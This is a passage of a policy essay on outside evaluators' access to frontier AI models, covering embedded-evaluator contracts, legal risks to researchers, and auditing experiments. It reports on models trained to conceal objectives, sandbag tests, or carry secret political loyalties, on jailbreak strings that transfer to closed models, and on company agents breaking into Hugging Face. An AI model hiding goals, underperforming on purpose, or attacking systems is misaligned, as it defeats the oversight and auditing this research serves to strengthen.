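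Within a week, Anthropic announced its first such evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It promised Faculty access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Evaluators would observe models during training, speak directly to staff and check whether the company kept its safety commitments, though the two firms were still working out the details. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture itself for now, but pooled or government sources should eventually provide the money, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported.

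On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture appears to fail that test, because it already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, doubts that METR is independent either, and points to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money.

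At the end of September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not explain how such a review should work, so a company could keep this promise by hiring a consultant to read its policies.

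### The dispute over publication

Amodei had written that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

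Developers' control over what evaluators publish was already normal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered that pre-release test results were confidential or needed its prior approval. It also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with good access, including the raw chain of thought and a version without guardrails. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

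Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

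The two companies had a legitimate interest to protect, because a description of how a model misbehaves may also reveal to a competitor how the developer trained it. But a developer that alone decides what counts as confidential can also hide a failure. Readers most need the evaluator to be able to tell them that something is missing and how much it matters.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced terms for METR that did much to settle this. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

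METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

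These terms are better on publication than what an annual auditor would get under the FRONTIER Act, so a contract can give an evaluator more freedom than a law would. But METR is the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, started in that tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company during the review.

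### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation while outside assessors were still negotiating with the company. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers emphasized the company's conduct. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers saw the terms OpenAI later announced as a retreat from that promise.

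Both accounts could be true. An employee may tell an outsider more than company rules allow and also be right that the company had promised the outsider more. Either way, as thezvi points out, the dismissals could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell assessors.

### The November agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its embedded assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations could, depending on the task, see model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to staff. The terms of the agreements differ considerably.

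| Assessor | Task | What OpenAI opens | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice (six people, four months) | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, after any redactions |
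| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts of the model's training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training (six weeks) | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Findings, after any redactions, but none about models used only inside the company |
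| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons as the work proceeds, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These agreements improve on the summer's investigation in some respects. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying, instead of answering seven fixed questions. Goodfire's work is a kind of white-box research that no outside evaluator had yet piloted on a closed model, as far as Charnock and colleagues could tell in January.

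Access to staff is much more restricted. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI's descriptions of the Apollo and Transluce assessments both mention conversations with researchers, but OpenAI approves the people the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under those terms, an employee could not privately warn Apollo about a problem. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

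Apollo also agreed not to publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were outside its scope and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused an attestation and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and honest mistakes, but the company could protect itself just as well by publishing a correction. The rule is also most restrictive when an employee knows something that nobody wrote down.

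OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood could not do this after they tested the monitoring system in the summer.

The assessors' financial ties to OpenAI also vary. METR accepts access and free credits but no compensation for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Goodfire's relationship looks more commercial. thezvi compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. According to the same report, Goodfire turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

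### How far this is from an employee's access

An OpenAI employee can have lunch with a colleague from another team without asking permission, and she can read the company's internal Slack channels, where staff discuss problems before anyone writes a report about them. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four assessors can read those channels. Slack would be especially useful to an assessor who doesn't yet know which records to request.

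METR had described what it wanted in an October proposal, a month before OpenAI's announcement. The proposal covered what incidents inside a company reveal about its models' aims, whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, METR wrote that experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

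The agreement with OpenAI covers part of the first subject, in a single training run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring was still pending because the two sides had not agreed on its scope.

OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The first claim is correct, and a pilot is a reasonable way to learn what works. But Altman's own phrase had set a rough standard, and Anthropic had agreed to something close to it a month earlier. The lack of common rules is a better explanation for the differences among the four agreements than for their narrowness. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward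 overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

thezvi noticed another omission. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and its announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

### What a contract cannot supply

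A contract gives an evaluator no access to a company that refuses to sign it. The White House Accord doesn't change this, because an evaluator could not enforce it. Governments can sue, and a court can then order the company to hand over documents. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what the state says were dozens of similar incidents. But these lawsuits examine harm after it has happened, and the state chooses the questions.

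A signed contract may not secure an evaluator's continued access, either. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio might have had a claim for the missing day, but an evaluator that sues a developer is unlikely to be invited back. The parties could agree on a fixed term, a notice period and an arbitrator, but evaluators rarely have the leverage to insist on these terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". The November agreements run for weeks or months, and the follow-up that Transluce hopes to begin in early 2027 is only a shared intention.

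The third problem affects everyone the developer did not choose. The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to an estimate that NPR quotes, and many of their staff have worked at the companies they assess or have friends there. Each developer picks from this small group and decides which subjects to open to assessment. All four of OpenAI's assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they exclude a researcher who studies discrimination, however well she would protect the company's secrets.

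Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes through which outside researchers can apply for free credits to query their models through an API. The credits cut the cost of a study, but they generally provide only the black-box access that paying customers have. The company reviews the applications itself, and rejected applicants cannot appeal to an independent body.

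## Whether legal risk or missing access holds research back

A researcher can open an ordinary account and test an AI model without the developer's invitation. If she doesn't, she may be afraid of what the company could do to her, or she may know that an account wouldn't give her enough access to answer her question. A liability exemption would help in the first case and an access duty in the second, so legislators need to know how common each one is. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers about this. The best evidence on fear comes from computer security, where outsiders have tested companies' products without permission for decades. The evidence on access comes mostly from what AI companies withhold and from the experience of the testers they invite.

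### Fear, threats and lawsuits in computer security

In 2016 the Awareness and Adoption Group, which NTIA had convened, surveyed 414 security researchers about how they report flaws to companies. *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* reports that 60% were concerned about legal action if they disclosed a flaw, yet 92% took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the company agree on when to publish. According to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*, the group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but could change how researchers disclosed what they found.

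A year later, in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues measured fear of legal action separately from actual threats and court cases. They invited 1,369 people from public mailing lists about security flaws, and 110 completed the survey. About half had at some point feared legal action over their research, 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court.

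The number of respondents who had given up work depends on the survey question. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target. But among those who had feared legal action, only slightly more than half, or about a quarter of the whole sample, said fear had made them change or drop a project. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that concern about it had led them not to study a target.

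The same survey compared legal risk with four other reasons for not studying something, including a lack of access to relevant data. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other reasons on average. They were also slightly more likely to disagree strongly, so legal risk seems to have deterred some people and hardly affected others. This may be the closest anyone has come to comparing the two barriers directly, but the result doesn't transfer well to closed AI models, because security researchers can often buy a product and take it apart but can't buy a closed model's weights.

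Legal threats remain common. For *Under Pressure* (2026), Doe and Whittaker surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists last winter, and 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat. Of all the researchers and journalists who had received one, 8% reported a lawsuit, and 63% had not retracted or changed their work. Across the whole sample, 44% said that fear of threats had affected what they did, but that figure includes fear of threats from criminals. Doe and Whittaker recruited through their own websites and social media, so people who had been threatened may have been more likely to answer.

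Surveys also depend on what people remember and choose to report. Wang, Geng and Kim (2023), a study described in NUS Computing's *The Chilling Effect of Anti-Hacking Laws* (2026), measured behaviour instead. They used more than 250,000 threads to compare two forums in a country that passed a law against intrusion programs in 2009 with an American-owned forum that the law did not reach. Among users who had written about security before the law, security posts fell by about 1%, or nearly 2% after an adjustment for habit. Newcomers and occasional posters cut back the most, while veterans posted about as much as before.

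That effect is small, and a forum post takes much less commitment than a research project. But the pattern supports the suspicion that all the surveys mainly reach people who continued their research. A student who chose a safer subject because of a warning in the terms of service is unlikely to be on a mailing list for security researchers.

Interviews show more clearly what researchers fear. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had faced legal risk, and eight professionals who help such researchers. They chose people with this experience, so the study can't show how common it is. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that researchers named contract law far more often than any other risk, ahead of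 the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Some had abandoned projects. Others had found flaws and told nobody, and strangers had offered three of them "life-changing money" for the flaws and their silence, according to disclose.io's *Above the Parapets*.

The interviews also help explain why threats are much more common than lawsuits. A threat with a doubtful legal basis can still take up a lot of a researcher's time and money, even if the company never sues. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often dropped the matter as soon as a client had a lawyer. The rarity of lawsuits therefore doesn't show that the fear is groundless, because a dispute never reaches court if a letter is enough to make the researcher give up.

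Some of the legal risk comes from anti-fraud laws, which safe harbor proposals rarely mention. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot treats rich and poor users differently may need accounts with invented identities, and a company could call that fraud. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to this risk, partly because recent changes to computer-crime policy led many to believe that they faced only civil claims. An exemption that listed only contract, copyright and computer-intrusion claims would not protect the researcher from accusations of fraud.

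### Lost accounts and locked doors

An AI company can stop a researcher more easily by closing her account than by suing her, because it doesn't have to persuade a judge. We can learn little about this from the security surveys, because someone who has bought a router to test still has it if the manufacturer objects.

The evidence on AI account suspensions is weaker than the evidence on legal threats, because Longpre and colleagues reported cases but nobody has published a count of suspensions. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found that their restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity. A study that compares several companies' models may therefore comply with one company's terms and breach another's.

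A promise not to sue or suspend researchers would remove only some of the obstacles to their work. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes the difficulty of testing health chatbots as patients use them, through a browser. Terms of service restrict large-scale testing, as do rate limits, bot detection, and CAPTCHAs. Testing through the API is easier but may miss behavior that depends on the account's memory or on safety layers that exist only in the consumer product. An exemption would let researchers automate a browser without fear of a lawsuit, but they would still need the company to let their software in.

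A researcher could ask for permission first, which should protect her from lawsuits and suspensions. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested this by having four researchers write to 75 makers of software and consumer electronics. They excluded companies that may never have seen the request and those that insisted on a phone call or other steps outside the protocol. Of the remaining 53, 15 agreed. The two academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the two independent researchers from 2 of 20. Four of the companies that agreed wanted editorial control over the report.

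AI developers may answer such letters more readily than makers of printers and drones did in 2017, but a system that depends on asking will probably keep favouring people with a well-known employer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society. Lack of money excludes others. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) points out that a thorough outside study can be expensive, and neither an exemption nor a bare right of access pays for the queries.

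### What the two indices record

Two regular reports score AI companies on their openness or safety, and both contain some evidence about access. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. It also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so changes in the companies' disclosure don't account for the whole fall.

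The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing resources, and how people use their models. Only some had let outside evaluators test a model before its release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, a zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that IBM scored 95 overall and was the only company to let outsiders such as auditors see its training data. IBM's example suggests that other companies choose to keep their training data secret. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies of that kind were much more open than those selling to the public.

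The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to June 3, 2026, and covers nine companies. One of its 37 indicators measures whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before release. Another measures support for outside safety research, including funding, mentoring and access to models. The index has no separate indicator for safe harbors, so it can't show whether companies that protect researchers from lawsuits attract more scrutiny.

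Its grades are also hard to use as a measure of access, because the reviewers grade broad areas and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The area that includes outside testing also covers the tests a company runs on its own models. In that area, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, and four companies got an F. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and the institute could not independently verify the claims of those that did.

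Both indices record what companies keep from outsiders, but not which studies outsiders gave up as a result. Published research is a better guide to that. Thousands of people had API accounts, and some must have been interested in alignment or interpretability, yet none of the papers on either subject that Bucknall and Trager classified relied on an API alone.

Invited testers complain about limited access, even though they have the company's permission and little reason to fear a lawsuit. This suggests that legal risk is not the main obstacle to research. Some told Axios that they had only days with a new model when they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several testers often share one connection with a query cap, which they reach before they can finish a large evaluation.

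For closed models, missing access looks like the harder limit. Fear of legal trouble led perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the security researchers in the 2017 survey to avoid or change some of their work, but most of those who had received threats in the 2026 survey stood by what they had done. Being willing to take legal risks doesn't give a researcher access to a model's activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that more data or computing power can sometimes make up for missing access. But for work that needs only an ordinary account, such as measuring how often safeguards fail, the threat of losing the account may well be the main obstacle.

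### Models that few outsiders could use in 2026

An ordinary account is less useful to researchers when a company's best model isn't for sale. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute puts the cost as low as $50 per run. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the release of Mythos, and Anthropic's promotion of it through Project Glasswing, as the most publicised example of a growing pattern of developers limiting who can use a model and citing security as the reason.

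Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export-control rules, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A customer who had just started studying Fable 5 would have had to stop even though neither she nor Anthropic had broken any promise to the other, and a waiver of the terms of service could not have helped her.

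The companies had good reasons for caution, since a tool that writes attacks on browsers is dangerous if misused. But restricted release means that the fewest outsiders can check the models that most need checking. It also affects people who wouldn't use the models for attacks. *Model access for third parties*, an online forum post, lists forecasters, grantmakers and mathematicians who work on alignment theory among those who could benefit from early access. Outsiders have even less access to models that a company uses only internally.

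### Genetically modified seed

In at least one other field, researchers mainly lacked permission. In February 2009, 26 corn-insect scientists, most of them at American public universities, complained to the Environmental Protection Agency. Anyone who bought genetically modified seed had to sign an agreement with the seed company not to do research on it. The scientists said they could not legally do independent work on many important questions, such as how quickly insects were becoming resistant to the toxins in the plants. They withheld their names because they feared the companies would cut them off.

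Later that year, after talks between the companies and some of the scientists, the American Seed Trade Association published a set of principles. Companies would let public-sector scientists study seed that was already on sale and publish what they found, generally under a single agreement with each university. Scientists no longer needed a company's approval for every experiment. Congress didn't pass a law, and the principles didn't give anyone a right to demand seed.

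Permission in the contract was enough because the scientists could get everything else they needed without the company's help. A bag of seed contains all the plant's genes. A university can grow the seed in its own field and release its own insects on the plants, and the company can't alter the plants mid-season or take them back because it dislikes the results.

Even so, the permission did not cover varieties that were not yet on sale. Scientists who want to isolate the effect of an inserted gene also need a nearly identical plant without it, and often only the company has one. AI researchers have similar needs when they want to study an unreleased model or compare a model with its version from before safety training. The principles were also voluntary and written for public institutions, so farmers and activists who wanted to run their own trials gained much less.

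Unlike a seed buyer, who has the seed itself, a researcher who buys access to a closed model receives only its answers and needs the company's continued cooperation for every query. The seed case therefore supports an exemption for work that a buyer can do alone, which for AI mostly means work on open-weight models.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

Opponents of an access duty can reply that researchers already have plenty to study because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable models. A scientist who learns how models come to deceive users by studying one of these may not need to see inside a closed model.

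This is a good argument for research on methods. A researcher can plant a hidden objective in an open-weight model and use that model to develop and check a technique for finding such objectives. A company can then apply the technique to its own model. Some attacks also transfer to closed models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of characters that made those models ignore their safeguards, and the same strings often worked on closed models. But they worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, which the team learned only by trying them on both. Even when a finding transfers, someone has to test it on the closed model, and that requires at least an account and some protection against losing it.

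Measurements transfer between companies' models less well than methods do. How often one company's model gives dangerous medical advice depends on training that its rivals did not copy. Differences in ability make the comparison harder. When the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the public leaderboard the institute consulted, although DeepSeek released a new model soon afterwards. The gap varies with the test and the month, but it matters most for behaviour that may appear only in the strongest models. For the same reason, findings from the small models that some people want the law to make laboratories release may not apply to the strongest ones.

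Companies that publish their models' weights don't necessarily publish their records. The five companies in the transparency index that publish their main model's weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't. But Stanford CRFM gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26 out of 100, and Meta was also in the bottom half. A researcher who finds a strange goal in one of these models can study the model closely and may still be unable to find out which training documents produced it.

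Some questions are about the company itself, and researchers cannot answer them by studying a substitute model. The filters that screen a chatbot's answers and the systems that watch for misuse run on the developer's servers. Checking whether staff followed the company's safety framework requires its records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outsider could have run a group of open-weight agents on her own machines to see whether they organised a similar attack. She might have learned a lot about why agents cooperate, but not whether OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm or how long its staff took to look.

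## What deeper access lets researchers find

A legal right to inspect a model's internals adds little if researchers could find the same faults through persistent prompting. Google made a similar argument in 2021 when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated, and their 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits started much of the current debate.

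### The argument against relying on black-box audits

An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. She has to guess which ones matter, so her report may miss faults. She also can't test the product's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, she can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later obtains the model without the filter. Asking the model why it refused is little help, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

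With white-box access, a researcher can use gradients to find the changes to an input that are most likely to make the model fail, instead of trying changes one by one. She can also fine-tune the model to look for knowledge that its usual responses don't reveal. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training, so a model that refuses all dangerous requests may still be able to answer them.

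The paper surveys techniques and does not compare auditors who had different levels of access. Some of its strongest evidence comes from image recognition, where gradient attacks work well because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. The paper acknowledges that several black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient attacks, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. It argues that auditors should be able to use both gradient and black-box attacks, because gradient methods find strings of gibberish that nobody would think of typing.

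Their most important point is that a finite number of queries can show that a fault exists but can't guarantee that there isn't one. Studying the computation inside the model could provide some evidence that a fault is absent, although the methods were imperfect. They therefore want every auditor to disclose what access they had, so that readers can judge how far to trust a finding of no faults.

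### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that graded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues cite this auditing game, in which the team that failed had only API access.

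According to Lamerton and Roger's (2026) summary of the results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asking the model about its aims did not work under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that a person can often name, such as "flattery" or "computer code", did better. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, on the theory that it had learned to keep its secret mainly when answering as the assistant. Writing the first words of the model's answer for it produced partial hints, according to *Spilling the Beans* (2025).

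Supporters of an access duty can fairly cite this experiment, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate. The team with only an API lacked both the weights and the training data, so a legislator can't tell from its failure which of the two it needed. The game also included no harmless models, unlike the later one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), so it could not measure how often a team with deep access would report an objective that wasn't there.

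The experimenters had also planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually. Taylor and colleagues say their own models may instead be harder to catch than accidental cases, because they were deliberately trained to fool auditors.

### Later comparisons

Later experiments used more models and measured how often auditors succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use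 a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A small AI auditor had to guess the secret.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its ability during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones did. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views.

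| Experiment | Mainly through prompts and answers | With deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | The team with only an API did not find the objective | A team with weights and training data found it |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Over 90% success in two of three settings | Better than reading the answers alone in those two settings, but below the best black-box methods |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, on the models that were easiest to audit | 40.2% with chat alone; 86.6% with the best black-box tool | 46.9% on average with white-box tools |
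| Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 5 models classified correctly | 2 of 5 once the team could also fine-tune the models |
| Lamerton and Roger | 0% until auditors knew the politician's identity, then at most 17% | Training data: 5 of the 7 samples that a monitor rated most worrying were planted |

Each row measures something different, so figures can be compared only within a row, and those in the last row can't be compared at all. The table doesn't support a simple rule that researchers with more access find more faults.

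In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tools used a second AI to write varied prompts. The most successful of these tools succeeded 58% of the time across all 56 models, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat. White-box tools often gave the agent more information than it could use. One of them, which altered activations to make the model more honest, led the model to confess to faults it didn't have. The agent investigated those faults, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

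Results varied by model. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user raised a specific law. In one group of these, chat alone found the habit in 1 of 16 attempts, sparse autoencoders found it in 8, and two of the black-box tools found it in 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with those, but when the agent had a model write the user's messages, the invented users worked at Anthropic, which revealed the habit. The hardest group of models had learned their habits from example conversations and were then trained most strongly against confessing them. On these, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

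The agent in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a human specialist might learn more from a model's activations than it did. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the way they packaged a tool mattered as much as the access it used, so their ranking may change as the tools improve.

White-box results also depend heavily on how experimenters make their test models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), white-box methods did better than prompting at finding a secret word, although a capable AI could also work it out from the model's hints. But Cywiński and colleagues found that narrow training data in an earlier draft of their own study had made white-box methods "unrealistically effective" on models of that kind. After they added unrelated conversations to the training data, hardly any method worked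 when the auditor asked directly about the word.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026) extends the comparison from chatbots to medical prediction software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws that the experimenters had planted in the software. It had access to the weights of only two networks, and neither contained a planted flaw. That part of the test can therefore reveal false alarms, but it can't show whether weights help an auditor find a real fault.

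Charnock and colleagues say that seeing a model's raw chain of thought can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a real lack of ability and notice dangerous reasoning. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have run a similar experiment comparing how many faults auditors find with and without it.

### Black-box tools that ordinary accounts lack

The success of black-box tools suggests that researchers can find a lot without seeing the weights, but it supports an exemption less than it seems to, because most of these tools aren't available through a chat subscription. A subscriber can't write the first words of the model's answer, make the model produce the user's next message, or have it continue raw text outside the format of a conversation. Cywiński and colleagues count such methods as black-box because they use only text input and output, but they acknowledge that some are "non-standard".

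The developer's API determines which methods researchers can use on a closed model. *Spilling the Beans* compared ways of getting models to admit hidden objectives. The researchers wanted to test prefilled answers against a fine-tuning method on the same closed models, but only Anthropic's API accepted prefilled answers, and it did not allow fine-tuning. A legal exemption would not have given them access to both methods on the same model.

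These functions are of limited use unless researchers can run them at scale. In the AuditBench tests, the agent did no better using them by itself than with ordinary chat. It did better when a second AI generated many varied prompts, which on a commercial service means many queries from one account. A researcher would therefore need the developer to switch on the functions and leave her account open. The developer could do both without revealing weights, so an access duty could start with these functions at much less risk than a right to inspect the model's internals.

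### Models that hide what they can do

The sandbagging game shows that having a model's weights may help an auditor little if the auditor can't use them well. The auditing team had 160 person-hours and the weights of all five models, but it relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It misjudged four of the five. It suspected all three harmless models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

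The team also had deception probes, small classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's activations. Using the probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. An untested tool may add little if auditors can't tell its real alarms from its false ones.

The team spent a further 80 person-hours with permission to fine-tune. It caught Cedar and became less suspicious of one harmless model, but it also dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, so it finished with two right out of five. It ran out of time to try fine-tuning on every model and test. Analysis after the game suggested that doing so would probably have caught the other sandbagger.

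Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test restored their full performance on it. Fine-tuning sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release mainly needs to know what it can do. Fine-tuning, which requires deeper access, can reveal this even when the reason for the earlier low score remains unclear, whereas the prompts did not reliably reveal it.

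The game had only one auditing team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. Black-box methods mostly worked on the simpler models in the practice round, though the team still missed one sandbagger.

### What training data can reveal

Lamerton and Roger's auditors questioned the models in five ways and found the secret loyalty only when they knew which politician to ask about. Knowing the circumstances that triggered it was not enough. An auditor who suspected a particular person could test that suspicion, but one without a suspect would have an enormous number of people and circumstances to try.

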